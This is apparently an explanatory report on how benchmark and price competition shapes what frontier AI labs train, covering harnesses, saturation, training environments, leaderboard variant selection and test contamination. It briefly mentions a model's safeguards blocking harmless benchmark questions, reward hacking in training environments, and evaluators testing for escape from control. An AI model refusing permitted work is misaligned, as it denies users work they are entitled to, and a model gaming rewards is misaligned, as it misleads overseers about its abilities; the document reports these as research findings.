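# How competition on benchmarks and prices shapes what frontier AI labs build

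## What do AI labs compete on, and how is it measured?

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of general ability. As of December 2026, the leaders are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT models and the ChatGPT app) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). The nonprofit research group Epoch AI, in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), placed Meta and xAI just behind the leaders, at the "near-frontier". Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other developers, most of them Chinese, publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight models in October scored about as well in cybersecurity as the top closed models had six or seven months earlier.

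Leading labs respond quickly to each other's releases. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out of a "code red" in December 2025, was a response to Gemini, according to 9to5Mac. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both released new flagship models between OpenAI's releases of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Labs compete most obviously for customers. They sell subscriptions to the public and metered access to developers, billed by the token, a unit of text that is roughly a short word or part of one. They also compete for investors. Hindustan Times, in *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, treated Claude Fable 5.2's test scores as good news for a stock-market listing that it expected later the same month. Labs also want prestige. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that people could eventually see the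 model as the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). There is less public evidence of competition for staff, but few people know how to train such models, and a lab near the top of the rankings presumably has less trouble hiring them.

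It is unclear how much the test scores that labs publish at launch affect which models customers choose. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) cites earlier work in which companies often relied on public rankings to choose a model. But of the eight computer science researchers interviewed for the paper, five had known little or nothing about such rankings, and seven mostly picked models on the advice of colleagues. These researchers were recruited largely through one university, so their answers are weak evidence about corporate buyers. Labs still behave as if scores matter. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) mentions an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on a single test.

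### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Older benchmarks were mostly exam questions. Many newer ones test agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. An agent needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and a budget, which is a limit on time, tokens, money or the number of tries. A published score depends on the tasks, harness, budget and scoring rule, and changing any of them can reorder a ranking.

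The harness can matter more than the choice of model. The ARC Prize foundation ran two OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments that a model has to explore and solve. It tested each model in a standard harness and again in a "provider adapter" harness. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the results in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

| Model | Harness | Score | Cost of the run |
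|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider adapter | 100.0% | $4,100 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% | $24,200 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Provider adapter | 98.2% | $1,500 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard | 54.9% | $5,500 |

Changing the harness moved Astra's score by 30 points and Sol's by 43, while switching models within one harness moved the score by 2 or 15 points, depending on the harness. Anyone comparing Sol's 98.2% from one harness with Astra's 70.3% from the other would pick the wrong model as the stronger one. A standard harness holds conditions equal between labs, while an adapted one may be closer to what customers get. OpenAI made the second argument in a footnote to its September launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, saying that it had changed two settings for ARC-AGI-3 to better match real-world performance and that the changes did not specifically target the test.

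Scores also depend on how much effort a model puts into an answer and how many attempts it gets. Labs let users set the effort level, and OpenAI reported the highest score at any level for each test. On SRE-Bench, where a model has to work out a program's logic without its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four.

Cost per task, meaning what it costs to have a model finish a given piece of work, depends on how many tokens the model uses, so the price per token is a poor guide to it. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, less than for its predecessor. But O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reported that the model used 275 million tokens on one set of nine tests, almost four times the median for competing systems. On average, each task took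 45 minutes and cost $26.54, which would buy about 660,000 tokens at the output rate. Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight researchers, seven of whom wanted rankings to show cost, the missing feature they mentioned most often.

A model's benchmark score depends partly on how the scoring rules treat errors and refusals. On one legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, a submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, gets zero on the main measure however good the rest is. Claude Fable 5 raised a problem that the designers of scoring rules had not planned for. Its safeguards blocked some harmless test questions, so testers had to choose between marking a refusal as a failure and passing the question to an older Claude model. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* says testers did both, depending on whether they wanted to measure the model alone or the product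 customers would use. The ranking firm Artificial Analysis recorded that the older model was used on roughly 8% of its tasks.

A single headline comparison can combine all of these factors. OpenAI announced in November that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, at about 5% of the cost per task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the comparison used Astra at its "xhigh" effort setting and Fable at its maximum. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard (a public ranking of models) had dropped nine on which a fallback model took over. The cost gap is too large for these differences to explain entirely, but some of it comes from running Fable at its most expensive setting.

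### Who keeps the score

Academic benchmarks are the oldest kind. Researchers publish a set of tasks, and anyone may run it. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, is a well-known example. Labs choose which results to advertise, and their choices differ widely. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) counted 231 benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, which leaves few shared results for comparing models. The label "academic" is also becoming less accurate, since 49.3% of the people who wrote benchmarks published in 2025 had an industry affiliation and 33.0% an academic one.

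A benchmark's popularity does not seem to depend on its quality. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular set of expert questions, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the mentions of the exam that Baack and colleagues found in launch announcements came after FutureHouse's estimate.

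Companies and nonprofits publish rankings meant to compare models on a common basis. LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, has people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Developers can't easily prepare for this by memorising a test, though Sadeghi and colleagues point to studies in which targeted votes could manipulate the ranking. Artificial Analysis, a company, runs a set of tests itself and averages the results into an Intelligence Index. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that scale are estimates and change over time. Lee reported a score of 166 for Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and by late October Mantell and Stewart reported 169 for the same model.

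Government institutes and nonprofit evaluators also test models, but mainly to find dangerous abilities and ways a model might escape control, not to rank models. The UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit METR both tested Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. Governments also use benchmarks made by others. Eriksson and colleagues expect these to carry great weight in deciding which general-purpose models the EU's AI Act treats as posing systemic risk.

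Finally, the labs write tests of their own. The launch tables for GPT-6 Astra include internal benchmarks for design, data science and moving databases, which outsiders cannot rerun. A lab may have good reasons for this, since a private test is harder to leak into training data and can more closely resemble its customers' work. But the lab also decides what counts as success. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had fully or partly created and then used to advertise its own model.

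### The November 2026 contest

In late October, five models from three labs were within three points of each other on the Epoch index. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first at 169, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at 168 and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and two days later Epoch AI's newsletter reported its score as 174, a record. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported the same week that Fable had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index, which both companies cite.

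Fable's lead on the Epoch index lasted about a week. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and Epoch AI found the two models roughly level. Two other rankings put different models first, so each company could truthfully claim a lead. Artificial Analysis kept Fable in front, with 65 points, but only at maximum effort; thezvi noted that the leading models all tied at 62 one setting lower. Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks that the research firm SemiAnalysis chose from fields where it expects frontier models to be worth the money. Even there, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, judged Astra bad at software engineering.

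In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organisation sets for employees. In an earlier round, which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, the leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at clearly defined work such as coding than at work that needs judgement. These tests cover only one organisation's work, but they show that a model with a record benchmark score can still fall well short of what a job requires.

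### When scores stop telling models apart

As models improve, benchmarks become saturated, which means the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer separate them. GPQA Diamond is saturated. The six models in OpenAI's September table all scored between 92.6% and 96.0% on it. Gemini 3.8 Flash beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 1.6 points on GPQA Diamond, although it trailed by nine points on the Epoch index.

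Labs now announce saturation as an achievement. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra had saturated FrontierMath Tier 4 (a set of very hard mathematics problems), ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench. ExploitBench scores whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities (security flaws in software) into working exploits, which are programs or inputs that use those flaws to gain unauthorised access or control. Once a test saturates, a lab that wants to show progress needs a harder one, and someone has to decide what it will measure.

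A benchmark can also become unreliable well before any model reaches the top score. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for raising it. Baack and colleagues describe a mild form, in which developers know what a test looks like and optimise for it, and a severe form, in which they train on the test questions themselves. Hong and colleagues compare the practice to a school teaching to the SAT. In the extreme case, known in slang as "benchmaxxing", a model scores high on a test but lags at the ability the test is supposed to measure.

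### Two claims to test

Some people claim that competition on benchmarks steers labs towards abilities that are easy to score. A plausible mechanism is that an automatic check that can grade a test can also reward a model during training. Epoch AI offers two possible explanations for why scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Labs may be working on each field separately, for instance by buying training data for each, in which case the choice of what to score could matter a great deal. The other explanation, which is a serious challenge to the claim, is that some general ability may underlie the scores, in which case progress would spill over into fields that nobody scores.

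The other claim is that labs treat risk the same way, testing and reporting the dangers that are easy to quantify and neglecting the rest. None of the 231 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues collected from 2025 launches dealt with safety, although labs often put safety results in separate technical documents. By September 2026, OpenAI had published a table of alignment scores in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, most of them from tests it had written itself.

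## How does a public score change what a lab trains?

Labs seldom explain how they choose what to train, so outsiders cannot trace how a benchmark result leads to a training decision. The clearest link is technical, since the abilities that are easiest to score are also some of the easiest to train.

### Training against an automatic check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts tasks and earns a reward when it passes an automatic check. If the task is to fix a bug, the model gets a copy of the program, tools for reading and editing it, and an instruction. It tries many times, and after each attempt a grader runs tests and records whether they pass. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the strategies behind the successful attempts more likely. Developers call the task, tools and grader together a training environment.

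Barber and Denain trace the current wave of reinforcement learning to o1, which OpenAI trained on maths and coding problems with checkable answers. For their Epoch AI newsletter in early 2026, they interviewed 18 people at labs and at start-ups that build training environments. The method has spread quickly. A product head at Scale AI, a data company that works for Google DeepMind and Meta, said in February that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

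Common training algorithms compare a model's attempts at the same task, so the model learns only from tasks it sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Environments therefore become less useful for training as models improve, much as benchmarks saturate, and labs have to keep finding harder ones.

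This method suits some work much better than other work. A program can check whether a software test passes, whether a proof compiles in a proof-checking language, or whether an agent has retrieved a secret string from a computer system. It cannot easily check whether a letter is tactful or a business plan is wise. One researcher told Barber and Denain that even in coding, many solutions may pass the tests, and the tests do not reward the few that are better engineered.

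Labs can extend the method by having a second model grade the work against a written rubric. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes data vendors hiring consultants and designers to write rubrics for grading slide decks. This costs more than running a test, and a loose rubric makes reward hacking more likely, meaning that the model gets a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality in an environment.

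Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in 2026 to sell training data, argues that most work depends too much on context to fit into a gradable environment. Watching an expert do a job well does not reveal which other approaches would have worked. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* also reports the view of Adam Hunt, a Cambridge researcher who thinks that programming and advanced maths keep improving while language quality and simple logic stagnate or get worse. Ho has a financial interest in his argument and Hunt is only about 40% confident, so neither view is conclusive. But the pattern they describe is what we would expect from a training method that needs a clear reward.

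Labs would lean towards checkable work even without public leaderboards. A public benchmark adds a commercial reason to want a particular skill, and it often provides a template for the training task. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with tests for the fixes, has all the parts of a coding environment. Prime Intellect offers bounties for environments, including some based on prominent benchmarks. One start-up employee estimated that labs ask for environments for training perhaps 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarking.

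### The market in training environments

Specialist start-ups build many of the environments. So do older data companies such as Mercor, Surge AI, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data and can staff a project with experts quickly. Labs also have teams of their own, partly to avoid vendors' margins and partly to keep their training priorities secret. Barber and Denain think it likely that software companies help as well, through partnerships such as Benchling's with Anthropic or Shopify's with OpenAI. They collected these prices:

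| What a lab buys | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | Mostly $200 to $2,000; rarely $20,000 |
| A replica of a website | About $20,000 |
| A high-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A contract with a supplier | Often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

Total spending is less clear. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. In *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, the venture capital firm Wing VC estimated that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and expected that to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even fivefold growth would leave spending well short of $1 billion. The figures may not conflict, since the first is a budget under discussion,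 not money spent, and the second is an outside estimate that covers only two kinds of environment.

Either sum is small next to the $19 billion that OpenAI is projected to spend on research computing in 2026, but environments determine how much of that computing is used. The start-up Mechanize estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, which is more than most tasks cost to buy, so a bad task wastes computing as well as its purchase price.

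Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from developers of foundation models. These figures come from The Information's reporting, as summarised in Chinese by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*. They include expert feedback and model evaluation as well as environments, so they overstate the environment business. Mercor is moving further into environments, and in July it bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs them.

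Much of this material reaches more than one lab. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, published in the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert (2026) argues that a few leading American labs pay enormous sums for new environments, and that the labs just behind them, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. Lambert argues that Chinese labs will be able to keep up on any test in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index that an environment can mirror, but expects them to struggle more in accounting, law and healthcare, where the useful data is more private.

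Later reporting supports the claim about sales. The six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to industry sources in a Forbes investigation. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, which relays the investigation, adds that vendors sell some off-the-shelf datasets to many buyers. ChinaTalk found at least nine American vendors with Chinese customers, and says that Chinese labs reportedly buy exactly the products that Anthropic and OpenAI bought, because the two American labs have already found out what works. Exclusive deals only partly prevent this, since a vendor that may not resell a product can still avoid repeating the mistakes it made while building it. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027, partly to win Chinese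 model developers as customers.

It is harder to show that these purchases keep followers close to the leaders. Chinese labs also train on the outputs of stronger American models, a practice called distillation, and ChinaTalk found conflicting evidence about which matters more. Lambert presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American ones, but thinks it naive to explain their results by that alone. In April 2026 the Chinese models did unexpectedly well on many minor tests but far worse than the leaders on a few unusual ones, such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2.

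### General skill and practice on similar tasks

A score can rise for four reasons. The model may have become more capable in general, or the lab may have trained it on tasks that resemble the test. The lab may also have tried many private variants and published the best result. Finally, it may have trained the model on the test itself or reported only the results that made the model look good.

General improvement is hard to isolate while labs keep their training data secret. The best sign of it is a strong result on a test that nobody had a reason to prepare for, so the Chinese models' results on minor benchmarks count in their favour. Training on one kind of task seems to help somewhat with others. Scale AI's product head told Kantrowitz that there was proof of some generalisation, but also "fundamental limitations". A founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to make but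 transfer less well to other abilities.

Training on tasks that resemble the test, which researchers call "training on the test task", can be legitimate. A lab that buys a spreadsheet training environment because a benchmark includes spreadsheets gets a model that is better at spreadsheets. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from putting the test questions into the training data. It is unclear how far the gain extends to other tasks.

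In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model three times with identical settings, changing only how much of the training data came from LM Arena, the leaderboard based on users' votes. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the same site. GPT-4o judged each version's answers against those of another small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested each version on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge.

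| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the exam score stayed roughly flat. The leaderboard's operators, who now call themselves Arena, objected that ArenaHard has no human voters and so does not show what would happen on the live site. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's rankings correlate at 98.6% with the live ones, but a correlation across existing models does not guarantee that a model tuned on Arena data would gain as much with real people. The flat exam score also does not rule out that the model became better at answering people elsewhere, because there is no particular reason to expect a little training on chat to improve academic knowledge.

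Arena's users repeat prompts, which makes it easier to prepare for a test that voting was supposed to make hard to prepare for. Of the prompts that Singh and colleagues collected from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. A lab with a large sample of recent prompts has therefore already seen some of the later ones, and the samples were very unequal. Google had received an estimated 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models combined had received 29.7%. Adding fully open-source models brings the open share to 38.6%, close to the 40.9% in Arena's own figures, so Arena and Singh and colleagues disagree less on this point than their exchange suggests.

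Other benchmarks raise similar suspicions. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) mentions an assumption in the field that developers get high scores on SWE-bench by choosing training examples that closely resemble its tasks. Nobody can check this without the training data.

### Picking the best of many variants

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it announced a score of 1417 on LM Arena for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Maverick that people could download was a different version. LM Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, and The Decoder (2025) noted that its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LM Arena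 ranked the downloadable version 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Meta told reporters that the entry was a chat-optimised version it had experimented with, according to AiNews, and Neowin reported that an executive denied manipulating scores. But Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times as he was leaving the company that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder reported. Epoch AI's independent comparison, *Llama 4 Maverick*, places the model 15th of the 101 it tracked at the time of release, a decent result but weaker than the headline score suggested.

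The customised entry was one of many. Singh and colleagues identified 27 anonymous Meta models on the main leaderboard in the run-up to the launch, and 43 including the separate vision leaderboard. Google had 10 between January and March, the start-up Reka had one, and academic labs had none. The practice may be older, since first place went from Google to OpenAI and back within a week in November 2024. Singh and colleagues think this was unlikely unless Google was testing several versions at once.

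Testing many variants raises the published score even if they are all equally good. A measured score is the model's true strength plus an error, because only a limited number of people have voted. If a lab tests N variants and publishes the highest measured score, then

E[max(s₁, …, s_N)] > E[s_k]

for any single variant k, as long as the scores vary at all and N is at least 2. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve. The best of ten identical entries will then score about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average, and the best of 27 about 2.

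Singh and colleagues entered the same small vision model in Arena twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Arena replied that the error margins of the identical copies overlap. That is true, but a lab can exploit this noise when it can keep the higher of two scores.

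The two sides disagree widely about the size of the advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent results for its simulation, reporting a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena says the researchers chose the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Eight of the paper's 13 authors were at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena depends on the leaderboard's reputation.

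Arena's estimate covers only luck. A lab can also make 27 deliberately different variants and keep the one voters like best, and more votes will not erase that gain, because voters really prefer that variant. Arena regards this as a service that helps developers find their best models. That is fair if the answers that win votes also help people elsewhere, but the emoticons suggest that they sometimes don't. Willison also objected that the unpublished losing scores would have shown how reliably a company builds good models.

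The leaderboard's September 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025) openly allows every developer to test several variants before release, and marks the resulting scores as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public model. This should remove most of the luck from the scores. It does much less to stop developers from tailoring models to the leaderboard, and the site still gives them the conversations from their private tests.

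### Training on the test and reporting selectively

Contamination means that test questions or answers have got into a model's training data. It often happens by accident, because labs collect text from the web, where people post benchmarks. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites audits that found overlap of more than 45% on question-answering benchmarks. It also cites a test in which GPT-4, now an old model, filled in masked answers from MMLU 57% of the time, far more often than expected by chance. Neither figure shows whether the contamination was deliberate or how many points it added to the models' scores.

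Some labs have had direct access to a test. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on the FrontierMath benchmark. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's funding of the benchmark became public only that day. A contractor complained that mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, which made FrontierMath, apologised. In a comment on the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, he wrote that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and that there was a "verbal agreement" not to train on them.

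OpenAI also owned the problems it had commissioned. Besiroglu said there was a safeguard, a holdout set that OpenAI could not see. But *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says Epoch AI was still finalising a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions without the solutions. The full safeguard was evidently not in place when OpenAI announced its score.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. A lab could benefit without doing so, for instance by using them to find out which training methods work. Branford and Kraft say the arrangement undermines the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking. They have a point about the secrecy, because readers of the launch claim could not have known that the company being tested had paid for the test.

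*AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), relays unattributed allegations from China's data trade that developers bought test questions to climb rankings. It also says that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after an audit of 138 tasks found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Faulty tasks increase the advantage from contamination, because a model that has seen the expected answer can pass a test that rejects other correct answers.

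Gordienko and colleagues estimate how much of a benchmark a lab would have to train on to come first by comparing the leaderboard to a rigged election. Each task is a voter that ranks the models, and training on a task is like bribing that voter to put the lab's model at the top. The number of tasks needed depends on how the leaderboard combines them. If it takes a plain average, the lab needs the fewest tasks when it starts with those where its model has the most room to improve. It then adds tasks until the total gain reaches the number of tasks in the benchmark multiplied by the model's gap to the leader. In a 57-task benchmark, a model that trails by 5 points needs to gain 285 points in total, which takes six tasks if it has 50 points of room on each.

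The researchers calculated this for every model on two public leaderboards. The table gives the number of tasks that the median model would need.

| How the leaderboard combines tasks | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Average win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Average win rate is the hardest to rig because it counts how many rivals a model beats on each task, so an enormous gain on one task is worth no more than a narrow first place. But a model's score changes whenever other models join or leave the comparison. All the numbers are for an ideal case in which training on a task produces a perfect score and harms nothing else, so a lab that really cheated would probably need more tasks. They are also for a typical model, and some models need far fewer tasks.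 Under a plain average, 14% of the models on the MMLU leaderboard could come first by training on five subjects or fewer.

The same arithmetic also applies to honest training. Lambert describes the Artificial Analysis index as a composite of about ten tests. If they all counted equally, a lab that trailed by 3 points could catch up by gaining about 30 points on one test where its model does badly. The lab would then know which training environments to buy first. This is the most direct path from a public score to a training decision that the evidence suggests, but it is an inference, because labs do not publish which environments they buy.

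### What labs measure in private

Some people in the industry think public scores matter much less than this implies, because labs decide what to train based on private tests and customers' results. Surge AI's *Benchmarks are broken* says that frontier researchers leave academic benchmarks to the marketing department and rely on human evaluation. Surge AI sells human evaluation, and its article doesn't name any lab that works this way.

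Labs' purchases are better evidence. Barber and Denain found strong growth in environments for office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One founder said that labs go by "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Customers pay for such work whether or not it appears in a popular index, so leaderboard position probably doesn't explain all of the demand. According to 虎嗅网, some developers also calculate the return on a dataset and retrain without it to see what it contributed, and they have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be a mess.

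A high score does not guarantee customers either. Lambert contrasts the "incredible benchmarks" of Google's Gemini 3 with its near-absence from the agent tools people used in early 2026. A lab that trained only for public tests would risk the same result, and most labs presumably know this.

But public scores affect at least some decisions. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for a model developer, write that a lab typically ends development with several candidate models that are about equally good overall but excel at different things, and that a clear lead on a public leaderboard can tip the choice. Meta even entered a variant that it had customised for a leaderboard. Even a lab that ignored every leaderboard, though, would find it easier to train for work that a program can check, because private tests also need a scoring rule. The evidence supports the claim that benchmarks add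 to the existing pressure from customers and the training method. This is weaker than Branford and Kraft's claim that benchmarks determine the type of systems that get built. No lab has published enough to show how much benchmarks add.

### Which gains are real

Better general skill and training on tasks similar to the benchmark's both improve what a model can do. A lab is more likely to respond to a disappointing public score with training on similar tasks, because it can buy training environments within months but can't buy general skill. The gain may not extend beyond the tasks in the training set, however, and a user whose work differs from the benchmark may notice no improvement.

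Picking the best of many variants does not make any of them more capable, but it can change what users get if the lab releases the winner. Meta did not release the Maverick variant that scored 1417, so people who downloaded Maverick did not benefit from that score. Selective reporting does not change the model, and training on the test questions mostly teaches it the answers to those questions. Outsiders can best detect such training with problems written after the model's training ended, or with a holdout set whose solutions no developer has seen.

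## Do rival labs end up pursuing the same capabilities?

Labs that compete on the same tests have a reason to train for the same skills, but they may also have a reason to leave a skill to a rival that is much better at it. Economic theory can identify when each reason is stronger. Leaderboard data up to September 2026 show that developers have become much closer in overall performance, although some have kept the same strengths and weaknesses for more than two years. Showing that leaderboards caused either pattern is much harder.

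### How rewarding one task can crowd out another

Economists studied this problem long before AI benchmarks existed. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) considers a worker whose job has several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. One of its examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher may work harder, but may also stop teaching creative thinking and writing to make time for the basic skills on the test.

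The same reasoning applies to a lab that spends effort a on a scored task and effort b on an unscored one. Suppose each unit of effort on the scored task brings in s, in sales, investment and publicity, and each unit on the unscored task brings in v. If the cost depends only on total effort, the lab's payoff is

s·a + v·b − (a + b)²/2

If v is smaller than s, moving a unit of effort from the unscored task to the scored one adds no cost and gains s − v, so the lab moves effort until b is zero. It then sets a equal to s, because any further effort would cost more than it brings in. With s = 3 and v = 2, the lab spends 3 units on the scored task and none on the other. If the first task were unscored and paid nothing, the lab would spend 2 units on the second. Introducing the score therefore eliminates all work on the second task, even though that task pays as much as before.

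The result is this extreme because the two tasks compete for every unit of effort. A more general cost function is (a² + b² + 2γab)/2, where γ (gamma) measures how much work on one task raises the cost of the other. The table keeps s = 3 and v = 2.

| γ | How the tasks interact | Unscored effort if the first task pays nothing | Unscored effort once it pays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | They compete fully | 2 | 0 |
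| 0.5 | They compete partly | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0 | They are independent | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | Each makes the other cheaper | 2.67 | 4.67 |

A public score can hurt a lab's unscored work, help it or have no effect, depending on how the two kinds of work interact. They compete for researchers' time and computing, since a lab can't use the same chips for two training runs at once. But scored work can also help unscored work when skills carry over from one task to another.

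A lab also has more than one worker. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) recommends giving the easily measured tasks to one person with strong rewards and the others to someone with weak rewards. A lab could organise its teams this way, although they would still share a computing budget. Even large organisations can still have the problem. Holmström thinks pressure for measurable results in BP's exploration arm probably contributed to the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, because it came at the expense of safety.

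Holmstrom and Milgrom propose weakening the reward for the measured task. They find that if an essential part of the job cannot be measured at all, the employer should sometimes pay a fixed wage. This remedy requires an employer who controls the reward. For AI labs, the reward comes from customers, investors and the press, and none of them can lower it alone.

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory directly to benchmarks. A lab chooses between activities such as pretraining (the initial training on a large body of text), fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning. One activity can improve results on several test questions, so rewarding improvement on one question can also raise results on another. Haupt and colleagues tested small open models on a common set of questions and estimated the cheapest way to improve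 results on each one. Fine-tuning was cheapest for about half of the questions, reinforcement learning for a third and pretraining for only 14%. Scoring labs on a plain average of these questions would therefore push them towards fine-tuning. The estimates come from a model with 4 billion parameters, and those for pretraining from only three versions of it, so they are weak evidence about frontier labs.

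### A contest between several developers

None of this includes rivals. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, add them by treating model development as a contest over several capabilities. Each developer i chooses its investments to maximise

u_i = 1/(N − 1) · Σ_{i′≠i} Σ_k w_k · σ(F_i(x_i)_k − F_{i′}(x_{i′})_k) − c(Σ_k x_{i,k})

The symbols mean the following:

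- u_i is developer i's payoff, N is the number of developers, and i′ stands for each rival in turn.
- x_i is the list of developer i's investments, and x_{i,k} is the amount it puts into item k on that list.
- F_i is developer i's production function, which turns investments into capabilities. F_i(x_i)_k is the level it reaches in capability k, such as maths or coding.
- σ (sigma) turns the gap between two developers' levels into a probability of winning a comparison. It equals one half when they are level.
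- w_k is the weight on capability k. The weights add up to 1.
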